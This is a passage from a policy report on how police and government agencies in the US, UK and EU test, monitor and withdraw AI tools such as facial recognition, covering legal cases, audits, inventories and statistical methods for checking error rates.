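A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the conditions in M-25-21 should still apply to the minimum practices. Those conditions may not apply to bans that exist only in the department's own directive. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal research group, told Wilkinson that any capable official could write a justification that explains away a conflict with other policies.

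Outside reviewers reached different conclusions about the department's openness. *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found the required information in the January inventory. It adds that the records contained little about how well immigration enforcement tools performed. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) wrote in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had not met even the administration's minimal standards. Both conclusions could be right, because GAO was checking the required fields before the April deadline.

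None of the FBI's nine high-impact uses in the Justice Department's 2025 inventory had a completed impact assessment, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ says AI use cases grew nearly 31% in 2025*. Other parts of the department with high-impact AI also reported unfinished work. Biometric Update reported in February 2026 that the FBI had begun five new AI projects to generate investigative leads. The department had posted no update when FedScoop checked in April. By then, the FBI should have finished the assessments or stopped using the tools, unless a waiver or a pilot exemption applied, but its published records did not show which of these was the case.

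### The Bridges judgment

British police have no equivalent of M-25-21, but equality law requires them to consider whether a tool discriminates. In the leading case, Cardiff resident Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police for using live facial recognition cameras near him in a shopping street in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had used the cameras unlawfully, partly because it had not met its duty under the Equality Act 2010.

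Public bodies must properly consider the need to eliminate discrimination. The judges found that South Wales Police had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was not unacceptably biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of its training data confidential. The judges understood the commercial reasons for this, but held that the force could not delegate its legal duty to the supplier.

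The court did not find that the software was biased. The duty is to take reasonable steps to find out whether it is, and a force that does so can meet the duty even if the results are unfavourable. What counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances, so the judgment sets no required sample size or pass mark. The judgment also concerns differences between groups, so a risk score that is equally unreliable for everyone could pass the check for bias and still be useless.

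A court can also rule on a tool only if someone sues. Bridges could sue because the cameras were in public places and their use was known, which is not the case with a secret risk score.

South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police later commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test their live cameras, which provided the kind of evidence the court had found missing. But the judgment did not lead to prompt independent testing everywhere. The Home Office did not ask for a test of the national photo archive's software until about three years after the judgment, although forces had been using it throughout. Essex Police's early assessment relied partly on results for another company's software.

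### What police guidance adds

In June 2025 the College of Policing published more detailed advice on testing AI. It advised forces to test all machine-learning tools on their own data, however much the tools had already been tested. Relying on test results from elsewhere, as happened in Essex, would not have met this standard.

A force should also check for bias by dividing its test data into groups and comparing the results. Bias can affect groups other than ethnic minorities. For example, software trained on domestic abuse records may work badly for male victims because the records include few of them. If the force bought the software from a supplier, it may be unable to correct any bias it finds without access to the code.

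The guidance is stricter than the US rules on pilots. A force can try a tool on live data with a small group of staff, but the output must not affect members of the public. The force must also keep the same version of the software throughout each trial. Under these rules, officers could not act on the results of ICE's licence plate pilot.

The College of Policing lets a force's own analysts test a tool, but tells the force to consider whether the tool's complexity or risks require outside expertise. The results go to whatever ethics body the force has set up, and then the chief constable must approve deployment. Avon and Somerset Police had an ethics group that had never met, so a force can appear to have this safeguard without using it.

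The College expects forces to take its guidance into account, but they can depart from it for good reason. A breach does not automatically make a tool unlawful, although a court could treat it as evidence that the force acted unreasonably.

### The British proposals of November 2026

On 4 November 2026 the government announced plans to turn some of this guidance into law. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promises that police technologies will need rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. A specific law would limit facial recognition to uses that are based on intelligence and proportionate to their purpose. The government and a new watchdog would write a statutory code of practice together. In extreme cases, the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force using a technology.

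In its response to the public consultation, the Home Office wrote that the government "intends to introduce" the new framework, which Parliament would have to pass. In the meantime, the equality duty, data protection law and police guidance continue to apply. Police use is expanding, and the government is spending £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans in England and Wales.

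Independent testing would be better than letting forces test their own tools. But the promised testing requirement covers only bias, not accuracy. The announcement also leaves open who counts as independent, how much bias would make a tool fail, and whether a force could use the tool before the results arrive. The Home Office funds the vans, so it would have an interest in the results of any tests it paid for.

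The scope is unclear too. The announcement refers to "any technologies used by law enforcement", whereas the Home Office response covers biometrics, facial recognition and similar technologies. On the narrower reading, the framework would exclude chatbots and many risk scores. The announcement also describes the replacement software for the photo archive as "without bias", although the laboratory's results support this only at some settings. The Home Office now expects forces to start using that software in 2027.

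### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts the main duty to test on developers. High-risk uses include face identification, scores for a person's risk of offending or becoming a victim, tools that judge how reliable evidence is, and many systems for asylum and border control. The developer of a high-risk system must test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and state its accuracy in the instructions. A police force must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

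For most police tools, developers will check their own compliance. For face identification, they can do so only if they follow approved technical standards. Otherwise, the national regulator must assess systems intended for the police. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated, the standards bodies missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025 and had published only one, on quality management, by October 2026. If the relevant standards are still missing when the rules take effect, more face identification systems will need an outside assessment.

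The Act does not apply to systems used only for national security, defence or the military. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act also exempts systems that exist only for scientific research, so it does not stop a university from testing an experimental tool. A developer can decide that a listed system isn't high-risk if, for example, it only does a narrow preparatory task. This exception resembles the American one but never covers a system that profiles individuals, so a police force could not use it to exempt a tool that scores someone's risk of offending.

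In an emergency, such as an imminent threat to someone's life, police can start using a high-risk system before the regulator has authorised it. They must apply for authorisation without undue delay, and if the regulator refuses, they must stop using the system and discard the results. This is a sensible way to handle urgent cases, but discarding a match doesn't undo an arrest it has already led to.

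Most of these rules are not yet binding. The high-risk duties for law enforcement were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. AI systems that form part of large EU databases and are in use before August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

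The Act's bans have applied since February 2025. Police may not use only a person's profile or personality to predict that they will commit a crime. They may use live facial recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack. Until December 2027, the Act does not require tests of the police uses it allows.

### What a test mandate found in California

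California has tried a much narrower testing rule, for software that hides race from prosecutors. Since 2025, prosecutors there have had to make a first decision on whether to charge someone using a police report with names, mentions of race or ethnicity, and descriptions of skin colour removed. The state encouraged them to use AI to remove these details, but required them to validate the software. It suggested checking accuracy on "a representative set of documents" and then monitoring it.

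Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested bc2, a free tool they had developed that uses a language model to find and replace the details. It processed more than 119,000 cases in 2025. At least 29 of the state's 58 county offices use it, 17 use other methods, five said they were not complying with the law, and seven did not reply.

The researchers requested police reports from every US state and received 4,879 from 42 of them. They tested the tool, bc2, on 1,067 longer, uncensored reports. A more powerful language model then looked for anything bc2 had missed, and people checked a sample of that model's decisions so that the researchers could correct for its mistakes. A report failed if a single detail remained, even in thousands of words.

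The latest version of bc2 failed to remove at least one detail covered by the state's rules in 3.3% of reports. The rate was 6.7% when the researchers also counted locations, which bc2 removes although the state does not require it. An earlier version failed in 30% of reports on this wider measure. It often missed abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man and clues in foreign-language text. The researchers corrected these faults, but they measured the improvement partly on the reports that had revealed them, so the rate on new reports may be higher.

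Prosecutors' offices using bc2 reported incomplete redaction in 0.7% of reports. Applied to all 2025 cases, that rate would mean about 830 failures, while the researchers' rate of 3.3% would mean about 3,900. Staff may have overlooked many mistakes during ordinary work. But the two rates aren't directly comparable, because the researchers' checks were very strict and longer reports offer more chances to miss something. It is also unclear how many of the 2025 cases went through the earlier version.

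The most important result concerns the law, not the software. The researchers estimated how well a statistical model, given different amounts of information from 1,445 reports, could tell which of two arrested people from the same county was not white. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), where guessing scores 0.5.

| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| The full report | 0.82 |
| What remains after removing the details the state lists | 0.70 |
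| What remains after also removing locations, hairstyle, and hair and eye colour | 0.63 |
| Basic facts only, such as the county and alleged offence | 0.53 |

Perfect compliance with the state's rules would remove only about 40% of the avoidable clues to race, measured as the difference between the full report and the basic facts. The law lets prosecutors see addresses, which can suggest someone's race in a segregated city. Removing locations and extra physical details eliminated 43% of what was left, though this estimate is imprecise because the margins of error for the two middle rows overlap.

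A mandate can therefore expose mistakes that a developer would want to fix, but a test limited to the state's checklist would have missed the locations. Walia and colleagues found them by asking whether the rule achieved its purpose. A British test that covers only bias could likewise confirm that a camera treats groups equally without showing whether it finds more wanted people.

The researchers who conducted the study also developed the tool, so the evaluation isn't independent. They published enough detail for others to repeat the work, which partly remedies this. They also relied on AI models to judge racial clues, and experienced prosecutors may notice different ones. The same team recently completed a randomised trial that should show whether hiding race changes charging decisions.

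### Proposals for independent evaluation

Walia and colleagues note that the Council on Criminal Justice, a US research organisation, was among the groups that called for AI tools to be validated before they are used in criminal justice. Its recommendation does not bind any police force. Other proposals deal more directly with who should do the testing.

The Northumbria-led study that counted 70 AI tools in England and Wales made 26 recommendations, according to Police Professional. They include independent national evaluation of police AI beyond facial recognition, compulsory transparency, public registers and stronger standards for buying software. National evaluation could save money, because up to 43 forces might otherwise each test the same product, though a force would still need a smaller test on its own records.

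The researchers also want more study of AI tools that work in sequence, such as a transcription program that feeds a summariser, which feeds a risk-scoring tool. If each of the three is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 86% of the time. Someone would have to test the whole process, not just each tool, to find this.

Police.AI, the new national centre, agreed to publish a register of how forces use AI and planned a first version for autumn 2026. The register would help outsiders find tools that need testing, but the testing would have to be done separately.

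In the United States, several states are creating or considering independent verification organisations, which would be licensed to check whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that approval should apply only to a particular version and use, so a new version, a different group of people or a different purpose would need another review.

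In September 2026, California passed the first law to designate these organisations, but the law does not require anyone to hire one. Connecticut has created a pilot programme with up to five of them. Illinois requires annual outside audits from 2028, but only for large developers of the most advanced AI, and only for catastrophic risks. A small company that sells burglary forecasts to a police department would probably fall outside the Illinois law.

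Kalkar and colleagues want these organisations to cover ordinary uses of AI as well, and to separate the people who pay for a test from those who carry it out. Otherwise a supplier could choose a lenient evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they could benefit from more demand for testing. They acknowledge that not every tool needs an outside check. Legislators could start with police tools that can lead to an arrest or a search, and make passing a test a condition of purchase.

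## Monitoring and withdrawal after deployment

A tool that passes a test before purchase can become less accurate later. The supplier may change the model, the agency may lower the threshold, or officers may start using the tool on a different kind of case. Monitoring should catch such changes early enough for the agency to fix the tool or stop using it.

### Logging every use

Monitoring starts with a log of each use. The log should record the software version, the threshold, the tool's output, what the reviewer decided and what happened to the person. Without the version and threshold, nobody can tell whether an update or a new threshold caused an increase in errors.

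Some forces already do part of this. South Wales Police and Gwent Police assess every archive face search afterwards and report the statistics at oversight meetings, according to the ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025). Greater Manchester Police's *LFR register of deployments* (2026) lists each use of the force's live facial recognition cameras. The table shows three deployments from July 2026.

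| Place | Faces seen | Alerts | Alerts judged correct | Arrests | Other outcomes | No action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockport | 13,244 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Manchester | 18,121 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| Oldham | 18,119 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

The Manchester outcomes add up to 15, although there were 16 alerts. The register also omits the threshold and software version for each deployment, and the reason officers took no action after seven of the alerts. It is still more informative than an arrest total, because outsiders can compare alerts with faces scanned and spot discrepancies in the numbers.

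### How much a clean record proves

None of the 32 alerts in the table was false, by the force's own judgement. To see how much that proves, suppose a tool's true error rate is *p* and someone checks *n* independent cases. The chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

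The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If a tool makes no errors in 300 checked cases, the upper limit on its error rate is 3/300, or about 1%, at 95% confidence. A tool with a 1% error rate would get through 300 checks without an error about 5% of the time.

| Cases checked, with no errors | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
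| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Based on the 32 alerts in Greater Manchester, up to about 9% of alerts could be false in the long run. The cameras scanned 49,484 faces, so the upper limit on false alerts is about one per 16,500 faces, well within the College of Policing's recommended maximum of one per 1,000.

A South Wales official told Computer Weekly that the force's live cameras had produced no false alerts for several years. This is good news, but the strength of the evidence depends more on the number of alerts than on the number of years. A run of 100 correct alerts would still be consistent with a false alert rate of up to 3%.

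The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and that the checks are correct. If one person walks past a camera three times, the three alerts are closer to one case than to three. Greater Manchester Police counted one of seven alerts on 13 May as true but unconfirmed in its June version of the register, and an unconfirmed alert shouldn't count as a clean case.

### Why small groups need more data

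Error rates by group are much harder to measure, because a random sample may contain hardly anyone from a small group. Black women were about 1% of those arrested in the figures the National Physical Laboratory used for its test of the police photo archive. If the same share of archive searches are for Black women, a random sample of 300 searches would include about three. Even if all three were free of errors, they would rule out only error rates above 63% for that group.

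To lower the limit for Black women to 1%, reviewers would need 300 clean searches for that group. A random sample would need about 30,000 searches to include that many. Checking every search for Black women and only a fraction of the others would take far less work. About 250 of the archive's 25,000 monthly searches would be for Black women, so a national team could collect 300 in five or six weeks. A force that ran one in 43 of the searches would need more than four years, which is a strong argument for monitoring shared software nationally.

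Comparing error rates between two groups takes even more data. If the true rates were 1% and 2%, reviewers would need about 2,300 cases from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a force checks only a few dozen people and reports "no significant difference", that is very weak evidence that the rates are equal.

An agency can do none of this unless it knows which group each person belongs to, including people on a watchlist whom the cameras never found. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) calls for all forces to test routinely for bias, including bias from who is on the watchlist. Essex Police did not routinely collect that information.

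### Checking cases the tool did not flag

A log of alerts does not include the cases a tool missed, so reviewers also need to check a random sample of what the tool did not flag. This works well when the target is fairly common. For example, if a tool selects documents that prosecutors must share with the defence, a lawyer can read 300 of the rejected documents and count how many the tool should have selected.

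Random checks are almost useless when targets are rare. In the invented crowd of 100,000 passers-by, the camera missed two wanted people. Checking 300 of the people it ignored would have a 0.6% chance of including either of them. If none of the 300 were wanted, reviewers could conclude that fewer than 1% of the people it ignored were wanted, but that limit is far above the 0.02% of the whole crowd who were wanted.

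To estimate how many cases the tool misses, the agency should plant known cases, such as volunteers on a test watchlist. It can also check more of the cases that scored just below the threshold, where misses are most likely, and correct for this oversampling when estimating the total. Checking only those cases would underestimate the misses, because a person whose face the camera never detected has no score.

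### Retesting and reporting incidents

An agency should retest a tool when its software, its threshold or the population it is used on changes. Rerunning a fixed set of test cases is a quick way to spot a worse software version, but it won't detect a change in the population, because the test cases stay the same. To detect that, the agency needs recent cases from the new town, camera or type of crime.

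A retest can come long after an update. The Home Office upgraded the photo archive's face search about two years before commissioning an independent test of it. A contract could require the supplier to give notice of any update and keep the old version available until the new one has passed a retest.

Staff also need a way to log incidents such as a wrongful stop, a missed suspect or an invented fact in a report. They should include mistakes that someone caught in time, since the next person may not catch them. Other users of the same product should also receive these logs. Tiny watchlist images caused false alerts in Essex, for example, and could presumably have done so for any force using that version of Corsight's software.

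Reports that stay inside an agency can't do this. Essex Police sent its concerns about accuracy and bias to an internal working group and a strategic board, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*. A fixed deadline for telling the regulator would also have prevented the ICO's 20-month wait to learn about the photo archive's bias.

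### Deciding in advance when to stop

A stopping rule sets out which results will make the agency suspend a tool. The agency should agree on the rule before deployment, when officers don't yet rely on the tool.

Suppose a police force can accept an error rate of 1%. It checks 300 random cases a month and suspends the tool if seven or more are wrong. If the true rate rises to 3%, there is about an 80% chance that the force will suspend the tool in the first month. If the rate stays at 1%, the chance of a needless suspension is about 3% in any one month and about 33% over a year.

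The force could reduce needless suspensions by checking more cases or requiring a second sample to confirm the result, but waiting for a second sample would leave a bad tool in use for longer. If the tool can lead to an arrest, it is probably better to suspend it before taking the second sample. A single serious incident, such as a wrongful arrest, should also trigger a review without waiting for the monthly count.

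Police chiefs had no public rule of this kind when they raised and then lowered the photo archive's threshold in 2024. In November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny, inspectors reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. That was about 32 months after the Home Office received the laboratory's initial findings. Nothing required anyone to stop the searches after monitoring had found the problem.

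### What the UK regulator's audits found

The ICO has done much of the outside monitoring of police facial recognition in England and Wales. Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* describes the ICO's report of 18 August 2026, which drew on audits of five forces. The ICO concluded that "compliance remains inconsistent overall". It made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part.

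The forces needed better oversight, training and records, and tighter controls over where images came from and how long they kept them. They also needed to do more to check that their systems were accurate and fair, which means that some were using face recognition without adequate checks. In an article quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, the ICO's Emily Keaney wrote that more forces were introducing live cameras with no experience of using them in public.

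In its earlier audit of South Wales Police and Gwent Police, the ICO read policies, interviewed staff, inspected records and watched demonstrations of the technology. It gave both live and retrospective use a "high" assurance rating, meaning it saw only limited scope for improvement. Of its 17 recommendations, two were high priority and none was urgent, a label the ICO reserves for clear and immediate risks to compliance with data protection law.

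The main improvements were to documentation, such as recording consistently how long the police keep data and reviewing policies on time. An auditor can't check whether police deleted an image on time if two documents give different deadlines. But the audit did not focus on the technology itself, according to Biometric Update's *ICO encouraged by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law*. The forces' rating therefore does not show how often the cameras miss people on their watchlists.

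If the 107 recommendations include these 17, the other three forces received 90 between them. This suggests that South Wales and Gwent had unusually good controls, though the ICO warns against comparing its audit reports because it tailors each one to the force.

The ICO can carry out compulsory audits by law, but South Wales and Gwent agreed to theirs. So did West Yorkshire Police, according to the ICO's *West Yorkshire Police* (2026). Forces with something to hide may be less willing to agree, so these audits' results could be better than those of a random sample of forces.

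In the ICO's research on how police facial recognition should be regulated, the public most often named accuracy as a priority (53%). The ICO could address this more directly by requiring each force it audits to run a test with known answers and publish the result next to the force's assurance rating.

### What public AI inventories reveal and omit

An inventory lists the AI tools an agency uses. US federal inventories can include a tool's purpose, supplier and stage of use, and the state of its safeguards. Even without test results, an inventory can show that an agency has skipped a step, as with Mobile Fortify's unfinished impact assessment.

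Comparing successive versions can reveal what is missing from the latest one, such as the deleted safeguard entries for ICE's licence plate reader. Researchers need to save old copies because an agency may replace them.

The biggest omission is performance data. An agency can complete every required field without publishing an error rate, the number of people affected or the number of wrongful stops. A tool that staff used ten times gets one entry, and so does Mobile Fortify, which has been used more than 100,000 times. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how much AI an agency uses or how much harm the AI could do.

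Inventories can also leave out whole tools, because an agency can't list software that staff use without its knowledge. State and local police in the United States don't have to list their tools in the federal inventories. In England and Wales, Police.AI's promised register could fill a similar gap.

An inventory would be much more useful if it also listed how many times each tool has been used, the date and result of its latest independent test, and the number of reported incidents. For a secret tool, an agency could give the same information to an auditor with security clearance. Publishing a test result would rarely help a criminal evade a face search, though a detailed list of the conditions in which the software fails might.

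### How agencies stopped using tools

An agency, regulator or court can end a tool's use, or its contract can expire. The five cases in the table are known to outsiders and may not be typical, because agencies can drop a secret tool without telling anyone.

| Tool | How use stopped | What led to the decision | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essex Police's live cameras | The force paused them and later resumed | False alerts and possibly early test results | About a year |
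| Bristol's child-exploitation scores | The council and police shut them down | Apparently staff concerns and an outside review | About seven and four years |
| Chicago's ShotSpotter alarms | The city let the contract end | The mayor chose not to renew, after years of criticism | About six years |
| South Wales Police's live cameras | A court ruled the use unlawful | A resident sued | About three years |
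| The Met's unapproved use of Auror | Use ended, and the regulator acted later | The force had never approved it | About 18 months |

Essex acted fastest, probably because it had logged its false alerts and commissioned tests. In Bristol, nobody had a reliable measure of how many vulnerable children the scores missed. An agency that doesn't know its tool's error rate may argue for years about whether there is a problem, though knowing the rate doesn't guarantee a quick withdrawal, as the photo archive shows.

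Regulators can act long after the event. Auror, a platform that retailers use to share footage and reports of shoplifting, isn't clearly an AI tool, but it reached the police in the same way as many chatbots do. *Free to use, never approved* (Heaton, 2026) reports that officers at London's Metropolitan Police used free accounts without the force's approval from March 2023 to September 2024. They had 375 active accounts, and in 2024 they uploaded personal information about 179 people, including three children.

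The ICO issued a reprimand and an enforcement notice in October 2026, about two years after the officers stopped using Auror (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak*). The notice may deter other forces, but it came too late to protect those 179 people. The Home Office's proposed watchdog could ask a court to stop a tool while police are still using it.

Court cases are also slow and may not examine how well a tool works. In a case described in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the court found that the force's policy complied with human rights law. The commissioner, Mark Rowley, welcomed the judgment and said the technology "works", but the policy's lawfulness doesn't show how many wanted people the cameras miss. Judges would need test results to assess the miss rate.

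The end of a contract is the most predictable opportunity to stop using a tool, since the agency knows the date years ahead. An agency can easily waste this opportunity, as New York's police did with ShotSpotter. To avoid this, it could schedule an independent evaluation to finish several months before the renewal decision and make renewal depend on the result.

A tool's results stay in case files after an agency stops using it. Police may still hold someone's photograph because of a false match, and a mistaken score may influence a social worker who reads it years later. When an agency withdraws a tool because of errors, it should use the log to find the people affected, correct their records and tell prosecutors about any affected cases, open or closed. Bristol can no longer do this for the children it scored.
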